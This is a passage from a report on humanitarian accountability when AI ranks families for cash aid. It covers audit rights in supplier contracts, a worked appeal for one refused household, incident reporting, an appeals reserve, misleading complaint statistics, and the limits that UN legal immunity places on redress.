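- a right for the agency, or an auditor it chooses, to inspect the system, its logs and where its training data came from, both during the contract and for a set period afterwards;
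- liability for AI errors that harm affected people;
- a usable copy of the agency's data, and the system's documentation, when the contract ends.

The programme needs the right to audit after the contract ends because complaints often arrive late. If it refuses a family in June, ends the supplier's contract in August and receives the family's complaint in September, it will need the logs and model version from June to work out what happened.

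CDAC Network says organisations should walk away from a supplier that refuses the minimum terms. A UN agency with a large budget might be able to do that, but a local group using a free licence from a huge technology company has almost no bargaining power, which is why the framework also suggests that organisations negotiate together. Coppi thinks the safest option is for organisations to lead the development of their own systems, using open-source software and trusted providers, but he accepts that most can't afford this in the near future. A shared UN computing centre offers UN agencies hosting and a safe place to test AI tools.

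Even a good contract doesn't transfer the agency's responsibility. The family didn't sign it and usually can't enforce it. The agency should repair the harm first and recover the money from the supplier later.

### Following one complaint

Suppose the bakery closed in March and the father of household 20417 has had no work since. On 20 May his wife learns from the voice message that a computer ranked the families, a caseworker confirmed the refusal, and the reason was her husband's wage. Without that message, she might assume the money had run out. The general notice about the system that CDAC Network recommends before the launch wouldn't be enough, because she wouldn't learn from it which fact about her family to dispute.

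The explanation has to be specific. "Your file lists a wage of $180 a month" lets her see the mistake at once, while a true but general statement such as "the model considered 40 factors" doesn't help her. The agency can also rerun the model without the wage and tell her whether the result changes. It may have to withhold some details, for instance if a neighbour gave information in confidence or if publishing the exact formula would help people cheat, but it can still tell her what her own file contains.

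Next she needs to reach a person, so she goes to the help desk and explains that the bakery has closed. Staff there send her case to a second caseworker, who took no part in the refusal and can reverse it. He sees from the sign-off record that nobody has confirmed the job since January. He visits the bakery on 15 June, finds it shut and corrects the file. The household moves up to 41,000th, well inside the cutoff.

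Correcting one file isn't enough if other families have the same problem. Perhaps 900 other refusals also relied on jobs that staff last confirmed in January. The caseworker should report this before he is sure. Under CDAC Network's incident procedure, staff log a suspected incident straight away and, for riskier systems, notify the senior owner within 24 hours. They stop further harm before they investigate, which can mean suspending the system or reversing decisions.

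The last step is to repair the harm. The programme owes the family June's $50 as well as the payments for July and August. The back payment won't make up for the meals they skipped, and they may have borrowed from a shopkeeper. An apology matters too, and so does a written correction, since another agency may have copied the wrong wage into its own files.

All this takes money that the programme may already have spent, the reason the agencies in Lebanon gave for suspending appeals. A reserve would help. Paying 60,000 families $50 a month for three months costs $9 million. Holding back 1% would cover all three months for 600 families who appeal successfully, but the programme could select only 59,400 at the start. If fewer appeals succeed, the money can go to the next families on the list. The reserve seems justified because it lets the programme correct mistakes, although it makes 600 families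 wait and they may object.

### Do aid complaint systems work?

The evidence is discouraging, though it consists mostly of individual cases and practitioners' accounts, with no reliable figures on how many wrong decisions get corrected. In Telangana, a complaint could reach officials and still fail for years, and agencies in Lebanon switched off appeals altogether. CDAC Network reports that many aid workers and coordination bodies are still badly equipped to act on what communities tell them. It also warns that software suppliers rarely design appeals for humanitarian settings, and that their standard procedures often cover only the staff who use the tool, not the families affected.

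Agencies can easily misread their own complaint figures. Suppose a programme wrongly refuses 1,000 families. Of these, 600 receive and understand the notice, 300 complain, 200 reach someone with the authority to help and 150 get their aid. The programme could report that it corrected three-quarters of the cases that reached a decision-maker, even though it corrected only 15% of its mistakes.

A low number of complaints is poor evidence that a ranking is accurate. People without a phone may never hear of the decision, and others may fear that complaining will cost them the aid they still have. AI can make this worse if several agencies use similar data and all leave out the same people. An agency needs to check refused families at random as well as run a complaints desk.

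A local NGO leader told a SAFE AI meeting in June 2025 that communities often prefer to deal with someone face to face. A complaints hotline is cheaper than help desks and reaches remote places, but an agency that closes its desks to pay for one may miss complaints from people who don't trust a voice on the phone.

### When the agency has legal immunity

A family that can't take a UN agency or the ICRC to court depends heavily on the organization's own procedures. An organization with legal immunity can still run a proper appeal. Where UNHCR decides who is a refugee, its procedures let people appeal a rejection to an officer who didn't make the first decision. UNHCR could apply the same principle to decisions about cash assistance.

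The 1946 convention that grants the UN immunity also requires it to provide a way of settling private-law disputes, such as claims for compensation, but people can't easily force it to do so. After UN peacekeepers very probably brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims. In 2016, an American appeals court held that this refusal didn't remove the UN's immunity. A family that has lost $150 in aid is unlikely to have more success with a claim.

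Other routes are more practical. The family can ask to see and correct its data under the agency's own privacy rules. The ICRC has a data protection commission, independent of its other bodies, that can consider complaints about personal data, though that isn't the same as an appeal about aid. If a local charity without immunity delivers the programme, a national court may be able to hear a claim against it. But if the UN agency made the ranking and the charity only handed out the money, the charity could also become a crumple zone, blamed for a ranking it didn't make.

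Donors have more influence over the agency than the family does. CDAC Network argues that donors can and should make further funding conditional on a proper response to signs of harm, and that they can and should sometimes require an agency to shut a system down. A donor is unlikely to investigate one missing payment, but would find it much harder to ignore a local organisation with 200 sign-off records that all rely on job information last confirmed in January. The organisation can collect those records only if the agency gives each family a copy of its own.
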